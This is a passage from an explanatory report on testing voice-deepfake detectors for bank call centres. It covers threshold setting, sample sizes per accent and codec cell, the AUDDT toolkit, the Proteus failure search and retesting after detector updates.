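The bank should choose its threshold first, for example the one that flags 1% of a labelled sample of genuine calls, and write it down before testing on different recordings. Berisha and colleagues want thresholds to suit each setting and change over time. The bank can do this and still run fixed-threshold tests, as long as it sets the threshold for each test before seeing that test's results.

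The fakes used for testing should come from generators whose output the detector wasn't trained on. Holding back some clips from a generator used in training isn't enough, because the detector may have learned to recognize that generator's traces. A bank usually can't inspect a vendor's training data, so release dates are the best guide. If the vendor finished training in March, the bank can test with generators released from April onwards. Some of those will reuse an older waveform generator or codec decoder, so the bank should also record which components each one shares with older generators.

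The speakers should be new as well, and the real and synthetic clips should pass through the same codecs, unlike those in *VoxENES 2026*.

The results should then give the false alarm or miss rate and the number of clips for every cell, and mark the worst cell. Attackers can seek out the cell with the most misses. Customers don't choose their cell that way, so the bank should also weight false alarms by how many people call under each condition. A rare cell still deserves attention if it contains most of the bank's callers with a particular accent.

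Results tables need a separate column for clips that a detector does not classify. On Podonos' leaderboard, Reality Defender's system rejected 17.2% of the clips, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds, and its published accuracy covers only the rest. A bank has to decide how to handle callers whose audio the detector does not classify.

#### How many recordings the test needs

Suppose the bank wants to cover 10 generators, 8 accents and 6 codecs. Real speech has no generator, so false alarms need 8 × 6 = 48 cells. Misses need 10 × 8 × 6 = 480. The number of clips for each cell is roughly

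n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a false alarm rate of 1%, give or take half a percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,522 clips.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 48 | 480 |
| Expected rate and margin | 1% ± 0.5 points | 5% ± 2 points |
| Clips in each cell | 1,522 | 457 |
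| Total clips | 73,056 | 219,360 |

Podonos' test contains 2,262 clips of real speech, enough to fill only one and a half of the 48 cells. One more generator would add 48 cells and 21,936 synthetic clips.

Lower error rates require even more clips to measure. A bank where few calls are fake may want a false alarm rate near 0.1%. Measuring that to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,350 clips in each cell.

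The formula assumes that every clip is independent, which isn't true if one person supplies several. If each speaker provided 10 clips and results from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.2, the bank would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many clips, or about 4,260 in each cell of real speech. Recording more people is usually better than recording the same people for longer.

Chance also makes the worst cell look worse than it is. Even if the underlying false alarm rate were 1% in every cell, the highest of 48 measured rates would typically be about 1.6%. With an underlying miss rate of 5%, the highest of 480 measured rates would typically be about 8%. The bank should therefore retest its worst cells with fresh recordings before concluding that an accent or codec caused the errors.

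#### When the full test costs too much

Software can pass one recording through all six codecs, so the bank would need only 12,176 original clips of real speech and 36,560 synthetic ones. Software doesn't reproduce everything a real phone line does, so some clips should still go through actual calls.

If each clip has to go through a real call, the bank can test each of the 80 combinations of generator and accent with just one codec, rotating the codecs so that every generator and every accent is still tested with all six. That takes 36,560 synthetic calls instead of 219,360. It could miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of generator, accent and codec, such as a Scottish clone from one generator on one mobile codec.

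A two-stage test still covers every cell, but measures most of them less precisely. The bank first tests 60 fakes in each of the 480 cells, which takes 28,800 clips. A cell with a true miss rate of 5% would produce about 3 misses, and one with 30% about 18. The bank then tests the 40 worst cells with 457 new clips each, which brings the total to 47,080 clips, about a fifth of the full test. However, the first stage might not identify a cell with a miss rate of 10%.

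For real speech, the bank can save effort by testing only whether the false-alarm rate is below 1%, rather than estimating the rate precisely. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 independent clips, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This works well for a very accurate detector, but one with a true rate of 0.5% would usually raise at least one false alarm in 300 clips. The bank would then need more recordings to tell whether the rate was below 1%.

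### AUDDT

The bank can use public recordings to find some of a detector's failures before it makes its own recordings. *AUDDT* describes a free toolkit that downloads 31 collections, runs a detector on them and reports the results by ten attributes, including language, accent, codec use and type of generator. By default, the toolkit uses a threshold of 0.5 for every collection.

In a demonstration, a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST and trained on ASVspoof 2019 was more than 90% accurate on three ASVspoof collections but 42% accurate on DFADD, which contains newer kinds of synthetic speech. The detector also flagged as fake 82% of real recordings that had been processed with speech-enhancement software.

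Some of the toolkit's low scores depend on how its designers label the clips. The detector's accuracy was 2% on WaveFake, a collection of real speech rebuilt by waveform generators. AUDDT labels these clips as real, but Amphion Team labeled them as fake when training Teffic-Audio. A detector trained that way would score badly on AUDDT's WaveFake test for classifying the clips as its developers intended. The bank has to decide whether rebuilt speech counts as real or fake before it can interpret the score.

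The toolkit can't fill most of the 480 cells either. Only three of its collections contain speech recorded in everyday conditions, and only two of its speech deepfake collections explicitly cover different accents. Its designers want outside contributors to keep adding collections, since any fixed set of recordings goes out of date.

### Searching for failures with Proteus

A test grid covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that searches for others. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detectors, built it to test its own product. Proteus applies everyday processing such as echo, background noise, compression and simulated internet calls, then records how much the detector's score changes.

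The program has about 110 variants of these steps, which allow more than 1.3 million sequences of three for each recording. To avoid trying them all, it tests single steps first, keeps those that change the score most and adds more steps to those. It discards any result in which a speech recogniser gets 15% or more of the words wrong or the voice no longer resembles the speaker.

In the reported run, 4,847 of 17,405 sequences passed these checks. The 100 with the largest effects all made real speech look fake. Adding echo and then applying a codec common in internet calls moved one real recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer making an internet call from a bathroom might produce similar audio.

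The processing steps also interacted. In one sequence, automatic volume adjustment moved the score by only 0.13, but MP3 compression then moved it by another 0.51. A bank that tested each kind of processing separately could miss such a failure.

The run used only four real recordings and four fakes, so it shows that these failures exist but not how common they are, and it is weak evidence that fakes are hard to disguise. In a summary on Resemble AI's website, Müller and colleagues call false alarms "the right failure mode for a security detector to have", because missing a cloned voice is worse. That may be true for a single call, but nearly all of a bank's calls are genuine, so a detector that often flags echo would make the real alarms hard to find and inconvenience many customers. False alarms also help anyone who wants to discredit a genuine recording.

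Resemble AI adds the sequences that Proteus finds to the detector's training data, for both real and synthetic speech, and then runs the search again. The paper gives no error rates from before and after this retraining. Outside testers would need to check the retrained detector on recordings and processing that the search never used.

Proteus tests for failures that ordinary processing can cause, but an attacker may alter a fake specifically to get past a particular detector. The attacker is more likely to succeed if they can submit many versions and see the scores. Authorised testers should therefore include people who know how the detector works. The bank can make such attacks harder by limiting repeated queries and not showing scores to callers.

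### Retesting after every change

A new generator, a new codec or an update to the detector should trigger a new test. AIUC updates its AIUC-1 standard quarterly, but a bank that tested only on that schedule could be exposed for months to a generator released the week after an update. Changes to the bank's phone system or its app's noise suppression should also trigger a test, since they can shift every caller's score at once.

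The retest has to include old generators as well as the new one. Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, studied FOICE, a generator that guesses a person's voice from a photograph of their face. They fine-tuned four detectors on FOICE speech, then tested them on speech from SpeechT5, a generator absent from that training:

| Detector | EER on FOICE before | EER on FOICE after | Change in accuracy on SpeechT5 |
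|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 16.3% | 0.3% | Little change |
| One designed to find features shared across domains | 27.1% | 0.2% | Improved |
| One that looks for traces of waveform generators | 56.6% | 0.4% | Fell from 38.7% to 3.9% |
| TCM | 43.3% | 15.0% | Fell by nearly 10% |

A bank that tested only on FOICE would have seen four successful updates, but the third detector, already weak on SpeechT5 speech, went from catching some of it to catching almost none. The drop may partly reflect a shifted threshold. The fine-tuning data contained more real speech than fake, which can make a detector more likely to label unfamiliar speech as real. The SpeechT5 set contains no real speech, so results on it can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a lost ability to tell real speech from fake.

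Fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage, as the other two detectors show. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing audio from older generators into the new training data. The bank can keep the old version running until the new one has passed every earlier test at its own fixed threshold.

Between tests, the bank won't know its miss rate on live calls, because it learns of a successful clone only when a customer complains, if at all. It can track the share of calls the detector flags. If that jumps from 1% to 5% on the day a new phone system goes live, most of the extra flags are probably false alarms. A fall in the share is harder to interpret, so staff could also place a few test calls each day using cloned voices of consenting colleagues and check that the detector still flags those calls.
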